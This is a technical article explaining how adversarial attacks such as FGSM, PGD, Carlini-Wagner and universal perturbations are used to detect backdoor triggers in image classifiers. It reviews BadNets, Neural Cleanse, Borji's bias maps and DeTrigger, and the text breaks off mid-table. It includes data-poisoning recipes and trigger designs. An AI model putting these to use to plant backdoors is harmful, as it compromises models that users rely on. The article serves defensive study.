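# Using adversarial-attack gradients to detect backdoor triggers in neural networks

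## Backdoors, adversarial examples and the gradients that link them

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier is about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary images, but when the trigger is present, it returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. For example, a road-sign classifier might recognise ordinary stop signs but classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

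Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest trainer can exploit both arrangements to plant a backdoor. The user accepts the network because it is accurate on held-out images.

Some methods for detecting backdoors use adversarial attacks, which come from another branch of security research. An adversarial attack uses a network's gradients to compute a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, that alters the network's output. A backdoor trigger is also an input change that alters the output, so a defender can attack a suspect model and study how small the perturbation is, where on the image it falls and which class it leads to. Adversarial attacks also work on networks without backdoors, so a successful attack does not by itself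 show that a model has one.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Most attackers in the research literature work by poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues picked a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on copies of them, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, added them to the training set and retrained the network. For a patch-like trigger, the stamping follows a simple formula:

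x̂ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

Here x is the original image, δ is a pattern of the same size, and m is a mask with one number per pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the original pixel stays where m is 0 and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) allow only those two values in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*. If m is 0.1 everywhere, the formula blends the pattern faintly into the whole image. The formula does not cover triggers that warp the image, so Fares and Nandakumar use a general insertion function instead in *Attack To Defend*.

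Retraining jointly minimises the average loss on clean images with their correct labels and the average loss on triggered images labelled as the target class. The attacker needs to keep both clean accuracy and attack success rate high. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the model labels correctly, and the user will reject the model if this drops. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

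A backdoored network can have both high accuracy on clean images and a high attack success rate on triggered ones. Gu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The network without a backdoor was 99.5% accurate. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and they failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Poisoned copies making up 10% of the training images were enough to produce these results.

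Road signs were slightly harder to attack. With a yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. A bomb sticker raised the misclassification rate to 94.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.1%. The team then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

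### Attacks that use the input gradient

Training a network involves computing how its loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is, changes with each weight. An adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input pixel. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one number per pixel. The number is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss and negative if it lowers the loss, and its size is the rate of change. The gradient is computed at one particular image and is accurate only for very small changes to it.

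"Small" also needs a definition, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three distances in common use. L0 distance counts the changed pixels, L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. A sticker is small in L0 and large in L∞, while a faint haze over the whole picture is large in L0 and small in L∞. A defender's choice of distance therefore favours one kind of trigger.

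The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ε for the step size. Every pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. To push the image towards a chosen class t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM tests what happens when all pixels move together by the same small amount. It is cheap, because it needs one gradient. But the sign function throws away the gradient's sizes, so a pixel that matters enormously and a pixel that barely matters get the same treatment.

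Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is a smaller step and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image, for instance one within ε of the original at every pixel. FGSM is the one-step case. PGD estimates how high the loss can go anywhere inside the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. They also concede that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where such searches do not reach, and a trigger could be exactly that kind of point.

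The same paper defines adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An attack solves the inner problem and training solves the outer one, so the network learns from attacked images. The effect of this training on backdoors is a separate question.

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look at the damage. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, fixes the damage and looks for the smallest L2 change that achieves it. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, which answers by the sign of the score, the solution is exact:

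r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

For a linear classifier with output f(x) and weight vector w, the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label follows the shortest straight line to the decision boundary, and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖. A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. This measures the distance to the nearest boundary. In the DeepFool paper's tests, its perturbations were about five times smaller than those FGSM needed, and roughly ten times smaller or more on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

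The Carlini–Wagner attack also looks for a small change, but towards a class of the attacker's choice and by a margin the attacker sets. It solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z_t , −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Take three classes with logits 4.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and let the third be the target. The highest other logit is 4.0, so f = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. A positive value means the model does not yet predict the target class. Suppose a perturbation shifts the logits to 2.0, 1.0 and 3.5. Now f = 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5, and the attack has succeeded. With κ = 0, the loss stops at 0 and further optimization only shrinks δ. With κ = 5, the loss is −1.5 and can still fall, so the search continues to widen the gap between the target logit and the highest other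 logit.

The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Carlini–Wagner attack as generally stronger than FGSM but needing more computation.

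All of these attacks treat one image at a time. A universal perturbation is a single change v that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, ask for

‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a chosen share of images

where k(x) is the label the network gives to x. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. If the current v already changes an image's label, it moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit ξ. It stops when v fools enough of the set.

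This attack is the closest of all to a search for a trigger. Trigger inversion goes one step further by writing the change as a mask m and a pattern, as in the stamping formula, and optimising both so that the network assigns many images to one class while the mask stays small. Wang, Zhang and colleagues do this with a Carlini–Wagner loss summed over images plus a penalty on the size of m.

### A toy example with 784 pixels

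How much a probe reveals depends on the kind of change it makes. A toy example is a linear classifier on 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, with every weight equal to 0.05. The backdoored version is identical except that one corner pixel has a weight of 3. That pixel is always zero in clean images, so the two models give the same scores and have the same accuracy on them. The table shows how far three probes move the score.

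| Probe | Clean model | Backdoored twin | Twin ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM step of 0.1 on every pixel | 3.92 | 4.22 | 1.08 |
| Random signs of size 0.1 (standard deviation) | 0.14 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| The corner pixel alone, changed by 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 60 |

FGSM does worst because the trigger contributes so little to its total effect, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the clean model, this is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Goodfellow and colleagues use this sum to explain why adversarial examples exist: hundreds of tiny changes, each aligned with its weight, add up to a large one. In the twin, the total is 4.22, of which 0.3 comes from the heavy weight and the rest from the other 783 pixels. The trigger's share is even smaller in larger images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the total is roughly 750, and the trigger still contributes only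 0.3.

Random noise changes the score much less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the change is ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and squaring gives the heavy weight more influence. DeepFool also depends on ‖w‖, which is 1.40 in the clean model and 3.31 in the twin. For an image with a score of −2.8, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the nearest boundary is 2.0 away in the clean model and 0.85 away in the twin. The difference is largest for an attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels, which must fully brighten 56 pixels to reach the boundary in the clean model but only one in the twin.

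The sparse probe is not always best. If the same extra weight were spread evenly over all 784 pixels, as a blended trigger might do, each weight would rise from 0.05 to about 0.054. The FGSM row would stay at 4.22, but the single-pixel probe would detect almost nothing.

The toy also makes detection easier than it may be in a deep network, because a linear model has the same input gradient at every image. Anyone who prints the twin's gradient will see one entry 60 times larger than the rest. In a deep network, the gradient can vary between images, so a backdoor may not show up on clean ones. For example, the twin's corner pixel could keep its weight of 0.05 but also feed a unit that outputs nothing until the pixel's brightness passes 0.5, and then adds 6 for each unit of brightness above that. A fully bright corner pixel would then move the score by 3.05. On a clean image, where the pixel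 is dark, the gradient would equal the clean model's in every entry and the first two rows of the table would be the same for both models, so only a probe that brightens the right pixel enough would find the backdoor.

### The shortcut hypothesis and its rival

Detection by attack rests on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut through the network, and that an attack will find it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give the idea its most exact form. Let δ(∀→t) be the smallest change that sends all inputs to class t, and let |T| be the size of the trigger for that class. Then

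δ(∀→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(∀→i) for every other class i

If the trigger works on every input, the first inequality holds by definition, because the trigger is itself a change that moves every input into the target class, and the smallest such change cannot be larger. The second inequality, that the trigger is much smaller than any change that would do the same for an uninfected class, is an empirical assumption. It depends on the attacker wanting a small trigger and on uninfected classes being hard to reach.

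Other researchers state the idea more loosely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues hypothesise a shortcut that produces the same misclassification whatever the input, and they expect attacks on both single images and many images to use it. In *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, Borji (2020) assumes only that adversarial examples made on a backdoored model will differ from those made on a clean reference model.

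Some direct evidence suggests that such shortcuts exist inside networks. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that appeared to detect only the trigger. In a road-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Fares and Nandakumar tested whether an attack starting from a clean image would use such neurons, which those findings don't show. They listed the 10,000 neurons that changed most when they added a patch trigger to an image, and the 10,000 that changed most when they attacked the same image adversarially. The two lists tended to overlap more in poisoned models than in benign ones. How clearly the overlap separated the two kinds of model varied with the architecture and the poisoning method, so the result supports the hypothesis only as a tendency.

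Clean networks are fragile too, so an attack on a suspect model may be finding ordinary fragility rather than a backdoor. The evidence for this fragility in clean networks is strong. With an FGSM step of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rates of two clean digit classifiers, to 99.9% for a simple one and 89.4% for a deeper one.

Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", unlike backdoors, which someone introduces. *Neural Cleanse* adds that an adversarial change fits one image and fails on others, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images. Universal perturbations greatly weaken this second distinction. On six clean ImageNet networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single perturbations that changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of images not used in the search, while altering no pixel by more than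 10 on a scale where the brightest values are around 250.

Computed perturbations of this kind fool networks far more often than random ones. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that its perturbations fooled ImageNet networks 34–51% of the time, compared with 8–10% for a random perturbation. Because clean models are also fooled more easily by computed perturbations than by noise, a defender who sees this pattern in a suspect model learns little about whether it has a backdoor.

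A trigger sends inputs to a single target class, while a universal perturbation only has to change the network's prediction, but this difference is also an unreliable way to tell them apart. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbation sent most classes of images in GoogLeNet, a clean network, to a handful of "dominant labels", although the algorithm had not targeted them. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. A detector that searches for classes that are unusually easy to reach could flag a dominant label as a backdoor's target class.

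Trigger inversion has the same problem. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the pattern that made the model answer "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the search had found a real feature of the class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) proposes that "natural backdoors", patterns that act like triggers though no one put them there, are widespread in models trained on clean data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, treats this as a primary concern and warns that a detector may mistake natural weaknesses in a clean model for signs of an attack.

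The two hypotheses are compatible, since a network can have both a planted shortcut and many natural weak spots. A successful attack alone is therefore very little evidence of a backdoor. The defender needs a comparison in which the planted shortcut stands out, whether with the other classes of the same model, with a clean reference model, or with the same attack on other images.

### Access, error rates and the outlier test

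Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor, usually before anyone uses it. Input-level detection checks whether a particular input carries a trigger, usually while the model is running. A score on one task is weak evidence of performance on the other, because the first is calculated over models and the second over inputs.

Methods also differ in the access they need. A white-box defender has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box defender can only send inputs and see the outputs. A black-box defender can still compute an attack on their own model and try it on the suspect one, because perturbations often transfer between networks. For example, the universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one ImageNet network, VGG-19, fooled each of the five others they tested more than 53% of the time.

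Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Fares and Nandakumar define the true detection rate as the share of poisoned models that the detector flags, and the false detection rate as the share of benign models that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random backdoored case scores above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

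A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 models in a collection of 1,000 have backdoors, and a detector flags 90% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones. It raises about 58 alarms, of which 9 are real.

Methods that compute one number per class, such as the size of the mask that trigger inversion finds, usually pick out a suspicious class with an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the calculation. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 20, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84. Their median is 71. The distances from 71 are 51, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 6. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 8.9, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed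 a normal distribution. The anomaly index is the smallest mask's distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD, which gives 51 / 8.9 = 5.7. The usual threshold is 2, so the test flags the model and identifies the class with the mask of 20 as suspicious.

Medians matter here because an outlier inflates the standard deviation, which makes the outlier look less extreme. The standard deviation of these ten sizes, including the small mask, is 17, so the small mask lies only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean.

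Exceeding the threshold of 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it sounds. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* gives a model above it a more than 95% chance of having a backdoor. But about 95% of values from a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the centre, which is a measure of how unusual one mask is rather than how likely a backdoor is. The test also looks at the smallest of many masks. If a clean model's ten mask sizes were independent draws from a normal distribution with a known spread, the smallest would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre about one time in five. With 43 classes, as in a common German road-sign benchmark, this would happen more than six times in ten. Real mask sizes need not be normal or independent, so actual false-alarm rates can be higher or lower.

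*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary and reports AUC instead. The test has stayed in use, though. For example, one of the baselines in *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) ranks classes by a MAD-based score over mask sizes.

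## Averaging FGSM images to make a trigger visible

An FGSM image made from one handwritten digit looks like that digit covered in speckle, and a trigger hidden in the speckle would be hard to spot. In 2020 Borji averaged many such images for each class and compared the averages with those from a clean model. On MNIST, this made a planted patch visible.

The method grew out of a gradient-free experiment in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. Borji and Lin (2019) fed a digit classifier a million images of random noise, sorted them by predicted class, and averaged each group. Noise that happens to resemble a 3 is slightly more likely to be classified as a 3, so the average for that class shows a faint template of the digit. Borji and Lin then drew a small x in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set, relabelled those images as ones, and trained a new network. The x's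 location stood out in the new averages. The same happened with a c-shaped patch on eights and an H-shaped patch on CIFAR-10 photographs of birds.

The noise method uses only the predicted labels, but it takes about a million queries. Averaging the plain input gradient over the training images took less computation but revealed the patch only faintly. Borji used the gradient to push each image towards a class before averaging, which reduced the number of images to about 10,000 for ten classes.

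### Sorting adversarial images by class

Borji's first algorithm has five steps:

1. Start from a blank image, white noise or an unlabelled digit.
2. Choose a target class and take several FGSM steps that lower the loss for that class, clipping the pixel values each time.
3. Show the result to the network and file it under the class the network predicts, which may not be the class from step 2.
4. Repeat for many starting images and every target class, then average the images in each file. Borji calls these averages bias maps.
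5. Do the same with a clean reference model and compare the two sets of maps.

This can reveal the class that a trigger leads to, but not the class whose images the attacker poisoned. The second algorithm looks for both. It takes each ordered pair of a source class s and a target class t, 90 pairs for ten digits, and replaces the loss with a difference of two losses:

x′ = clip( x − ε·sign(∇ₓ[ L(θ, x, t) − L(θ, x, s) ]) )

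Each step makes t more likely and s less likely. The class s may differ from the digit in the starting image. Borji groups the results by s and the predicted class, so the averages form a ten-by-ten grid.

Most runs used ten steps, with ε at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the clipping only keeps pixels in the valid range, ten steps of 0.1 can turn a black pixel white. Unlike an attacker who wants to hide the change, a defender can make one this large, and a trigger that responds only to bright pixels might require it.

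### What the maps showed on MNIST

Borji planted four backdoors, which made networks classify 8 as 9, 0 as 3, 4 as 7 and 2 as 5 when the image contained a patch. For each backdoor, Borji trained a convolutional network on clean digits, added the patch to 2,000 random images of the source digit (about a third of that class), relabelled them as the target digit and fine-tuned the network. Both the clean and the backdoored networks were more than 95% accurate on clean test images. The backdoored networks classified almost all patched images of the source digit as the target digit.

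In the 8-to-9 attack, the backdoored network's map for 9 was bright in the top-right corner, where the patch had been. The clean network's map was dark there, and the maps for the other digits looked much the same in both networks. Blank images, noise and real digits all worked as starting points. Borji found the maps made from real digits with ε = 0.1 most appealing. The other three attacks gave similar results.

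Inspecting maps by eye is practical with ten classes but not with a thousand, so Borji also computed the Euclidean distance between the two networks' maps for each class, using 1,000 adversarial images per class. The distances peaked at either the source or the target class, so a defender can infer from a peak that the class is involved in the attack, but not which role it has. The grid from the second algorithm was more informative because the C-shaped patch appeared in the column for 9 whichever source class the attack was pushing away from. Pushing away from 8 sometimes also highlighted the patch region.

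Borji fine-tuned each backdoored network from a clean one, so the two shared most of what they had learned, which made the comparison easier than it would be for many defenders. Someone who downloads a finished model may have no clean earlier version to compare it with, and if they use a separately trained network instead, its maps could differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Borji noticed little change in the clean models' maps between experiments, which suggests that such differences are small on MNIST, but did not measure how far apart two clean models' maps can be. That measurement is needed to set a threshold or estimate a false-alarm rate.

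### Why a fixed patch survives the averaging

The change that an attack makes to image number i has a part s that is the same for every image and a part rᵢ that depends on the image. Over N images, the average change is

s + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

If the image-specific parts are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while s keeps its full size.

If one FGSM step of 0.1 is applied to each of 1,000 digit images, a dark corner pixel inside the trigger brightens every time, so its average value is 0.1. A dark pixel outside the trigger might brighten in half of the images. In the other half, the step would darken it, but clipping holds it at zero, so its average is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.0016. The gap between the two averages is about 31 times that error. With only ten images, the gap would be about three times the error, and some of the other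 700-odd pixels would look like part of the trigger by chance.

FGSM's equal step sizes are less of a problem in an average than in a single attack, because the average measures how consistently a pixel moves in one direction, and a trigger pixel can move very consistently.

Averaging also preserves the ordinary features of a class, because they are consistent too, which is why Borji's maps resemble digits. A patch in the top-right corner is easy to see because no 9 has ink there, but a trigger shaped like part of a 9 could blend into the template. Averaging has no effect when the attack starts from a blank image, because the attack produces the same image every time. The patch is visible in that case because there is no digit to affect the attack.

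*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) measures this consistency directly and compares it across classes within one model, so it needs no clean reference. For each class, it computes the gradient of the class's logit on a set of clean images and keeps the positive values as a heatmap. It then converts the heatmaps to black-and-white masks and counts the pixels that differ between images. In a backdoored road-sign network, the masks for the target class were unusually stable. An outlier test on this count alone gave the target class an anomaly index of 2.9, above the threshold of 2, but also flagged two other classes. Adding measures of how sparse and smooth the heatmaps were raised the target's index to 4.03 and removed both false positives.

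### Triggers that move or vary

In a second experiment, Borji put the patch in a random blank area of each poisoned image. The map for 9 then had C-shaped marks all over it. The distances between the two networks' maps became less regular and only sometimes indicated which classes were affected.

The marks were visible probably because FGSM changes every pixel at once and can draw partial patches in many places on the same image. If an attack drew only one patch per image, in one of 25 equally likely places, the gap between a trigger pixel and its surroundings would fall from 0.05 to 0.002 with the numbers above, barely more than the standard error. Making the trigger stand out from the noise as clearly as before would take 625 times as many images.

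In the third experiment, Borji replaced the patch in the 8-to-9 attack with subtler changes. One version doubled the brightness of the poisoned digits, and the other added a randomly chosen 9 at 10% strength. The map for 9 seemed to differ most from the clean model's, and the distances were consistent with this, but Borji wrote that it needed further investigation.

These results are a poor test of the detector because the attacks barely worked. The networks assigned only a tiny fraction of the altered digits to the target class, so there was hardly a backdoor to find. The wrong labels alone may also explain the difference in the maps, since fine-tuning a network on 2,000 eights labelled as nines could blur its representation of a 9. A control network fine-tuned on the same mislabelled eights without the trigger would have separated the two explanations.

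A faint trigger is not necessarily hard for this kind of method to detect. Huang and colleagues tested a translucent pattern that covered the whole image, with a transparency of 10%, and their detector gave the backdoored network an anomaly index of 2.24, compared with 1.34 for a clean network. Their pattern was the same in every poisoned image, while Borji blended in a different 9 each time, so his poisoned images had much less in common for averaging to bring out.

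If an attacker computes a separate trigger for every image, the triggers may have nothing in common for averaging to reveal. An adversarial attack that starts from a clean image may also fail to find such a trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran PGD towards the target class of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. PGD reached the target class on 98% of images when the backdoor used a fixed patch and on 22% when it used image-specific triggers. Even these successes may come from ordinary features of the target class rather than from the backdoor.

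Borji writes that the attack in the algorithm need not target a class, but an untargeted attack may leave few images to average for the backdoor's target class. When Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on their backdoored networks, the target class was among the least common predictions. With a warping trigger on CIFAR-10, it accounted for only 1% of them. Untargeted attacks favour the target class in some other backdoored models, but targeting each class in turn is safer.

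Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) write in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that newer attacks, including warps, can defeat some older detectors. They discuss NeuronInspect among those detectors, but tested only one of them, Neural Cleanse.

### DeTrigger and federated learning

Borji's method requires a person to inspect the maps or a clean model whose maps can be subtracted. *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) automates a similar idea for federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. The server has no access to the data, so a malicious device can send back a backdoored copy. Detection has to be fast because the server must check many models in every round.

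Lee and colleagues first repeated the demonstration on MNIST. They trained five clean models and five backdoored ones, using four white bars in the top-left corner as the trigger, and averaged each model's input gradients over ten clean images. The bars were visible in the averages from all five backdoored models. This result is clearer than the one Borji and Lin got from plain gradients, perhaps because Lee and colleagues used heavier poisoning. They put the trigger on half of each malicious client's training data, whereas Borji and Lin poisoned half of one class.

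For each client's model and each possible target class, DeTrigger computes the input gradient on a small set of clean images and keeps only the elements that push the prediction towards that class. It averages them over the images, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and makes a mask of the pixels above 0.5. It then pastes the processed gradient into the masked area of the test images and repeats the calculation, because a real patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them. Unlike FGSM, it uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign.

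DeTrigger also divides the logits by a "temperature" of 5 before converting them to probabilities. In an example that Lee and colleagues show, this reduced the L1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel differences) between the recovered and true triggers from 51.4 to 13.6. They suggest that a higher temperature moves an image closer to the decision boundary, where they believe the backdoor region lies. The formula for the gradient offers a simpler explanation. For a target class t and temperature T, it is

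∇ₓL = (1/T) · [ Σᵢ pᵢ∇ₓZᵢ − ∇ₓZ_t ]

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Suppose an image's correct class has a logit of 10 and the other nine classes have 0. At T = 1, the correct class has a probability of almost 1, so the gradient contains as much "erase this digit" as "draw the target". At T = 5, that probability is 0.45, and the part that depends most on the particular image has about half the weight of the target's part.

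To find which of the recovered patterns are triggers, DeTrigger first computes each pattern's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and treats a value below a threshold as suspicious. On a black-and-white mask, a solid 4-by-4 square away from the edges has a total variation of 16, while 16 isolated pixels have 64. Some patterns from honest clients fell below the threshold and some from malicious clients exceeded it, so DeTrigger also pastes each suspected trigger onto clean images and flags the model if its predictions change to the suspected class. It then tries each confirmed trigger on the remaining models.

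DeTrigger keeps the flagged models but zeroes the weights that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. Lee and colleagues justify this with an experiment in which only the malicious clients had images of the digits 7 to 9. Discarding those clients' models cut the attack success rate from 50% to 2%, but also cut accuracy on those digits from 90% to 38%.

The main tests used 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, and a red square as the trigger. The table gives the reductions from pruning for four combinations of dataset and network. STL-10 is a set of photographs three times as wide and three times as tall as CIFAR's.

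| Dataset and network | Reduction in attack success | Reduction in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two-layer network | 87.7% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, two-layer network | 98.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| STL-10, ResNet18 | 97.6% | 2.1% |

Checking 50 clients took about 0.71 seconds, and Neural Cleanse took 251 times as long. Ten clean images were enough for good results, but with a single image the method blocked only about 60% of attacks.

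DeTrigger extends the MNIST demonstration to colour photographs and larger networks, and tests whether a recovered pattern works as a trigger. It also gives some evidence against judging recovered patterns by eye. On STL-10, the recovered pattern did not clearly resemble the red square, but pruning with it removed nearly all of the attack's success.

All the triggers in these tests were patches or small groups of bars and lines, which suit a detector that looks for compact patterns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose a trigger with high total variation. They propose adjusting the threshold, which would presumably flag more honest clients too. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) warn that federated defences tested only on synthetic patches can look more robust than they are. They planted a backdoor triggered by sunglasses edited naturally onto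 faces, so the trigger's shape and position change with each face.

Malicious clients can also split a trigger so that each trains on a different piece. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that the shared model then responds to the pieces separately. The best single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% when every attacker had trained on the whole trigger. DeTrigger's last check relies on a trigger recovered from one client working on the others, so it could miss a client that had trained on a different piece.

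## Neural Cleanse and later searches for a universal trigger

Borji's method and DeTrigger run an attack or compute gradients on each image separately, then average the results. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 detector from Wang and colleagues, uses trigger inversion to search directly for a perturbation shared across images. For each class, it optimises one mask and one pattern against many clean images at once.

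This is a universal attack like the one from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, except that it targets a chosen class and penalises the size of the image area it replaces, instead of limiting the strength of a change to the whole image.

### One search for each class

For a class t, the search solves

minimise over m and δ: average over x of ℓ( f((1 − m)·x + m·δ), t ) + λ·|m|

The expression inside f is the stamping formula, but now the mask m and the pattern δ are the unknowns. The loss ℓ is low when the network assigns the stamped image to t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so for a solid 4-by-4 square it is 16. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them gradually.

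λ sets the price of a pixel. Covering a pixel slightly more is worthwhile only if it lowers the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working, and if it is too low, the mask stays larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images go to t. All the masks then have similar success rates, which makes their sizes comparable.

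In the toy example, the probe that minimised the number of changed pixels had to change 56 in the clean model and one in its backdoored twin. Neural Cleanse looks for the same kind of difference between the classes of one deep network. It applies the outlier test to the mask sizes and flags any class whose mask is small enough to give an anomaly index above 2.

The running time grows with the number of classes. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole test took 5.2 hours. For the largest networks it could take 17 days. A faster version stops all the searches early, then finishes only the 100 with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random, which show how large a normal mask is. This reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours and barely changed the anomaly index.

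### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. In four of the backdoored networks, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. One of these four classified MNIST digits, one classified German road signs, and two classified faces, from the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets. The other two backdoored networks were face networks from an earlier project, the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to activate particular neurons. Their triggers covered 7% of the image.

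All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all six clean networks had an index below 2. The test always flagged the true target class, but it also flagged 23 other classes in the YouTube Face network and one in a Trojan Attack network. The sample was so small that all six clean networks would pass about one time in 20 even if the true false-alarm rate were 39%.

The recovered masks were smaller than the planted triggers in every case, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts.

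| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12 |
| Road signs | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 23 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger. In the Trojan Attack networks, it appeared elsewhere and looked different, and the neurons it excited most were mostly different from those the real trigger excited most. The search can therefore identify the target class without finding the attacker's trigger.

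Even an inexact pattern helped repair the networks. The team fine-tuned each network briefly on clean images, some of them stamped with the recovered pattern but correctly labelled. This reduced the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks.

### When the smallest mask does not stand out

The outlier test works only if the target class has a small mask and most other classes have larger ones. The table starts with the ten invented mask sizes used earlier to explain the test, then varies them.

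| Case | Ten mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of smallest mask |
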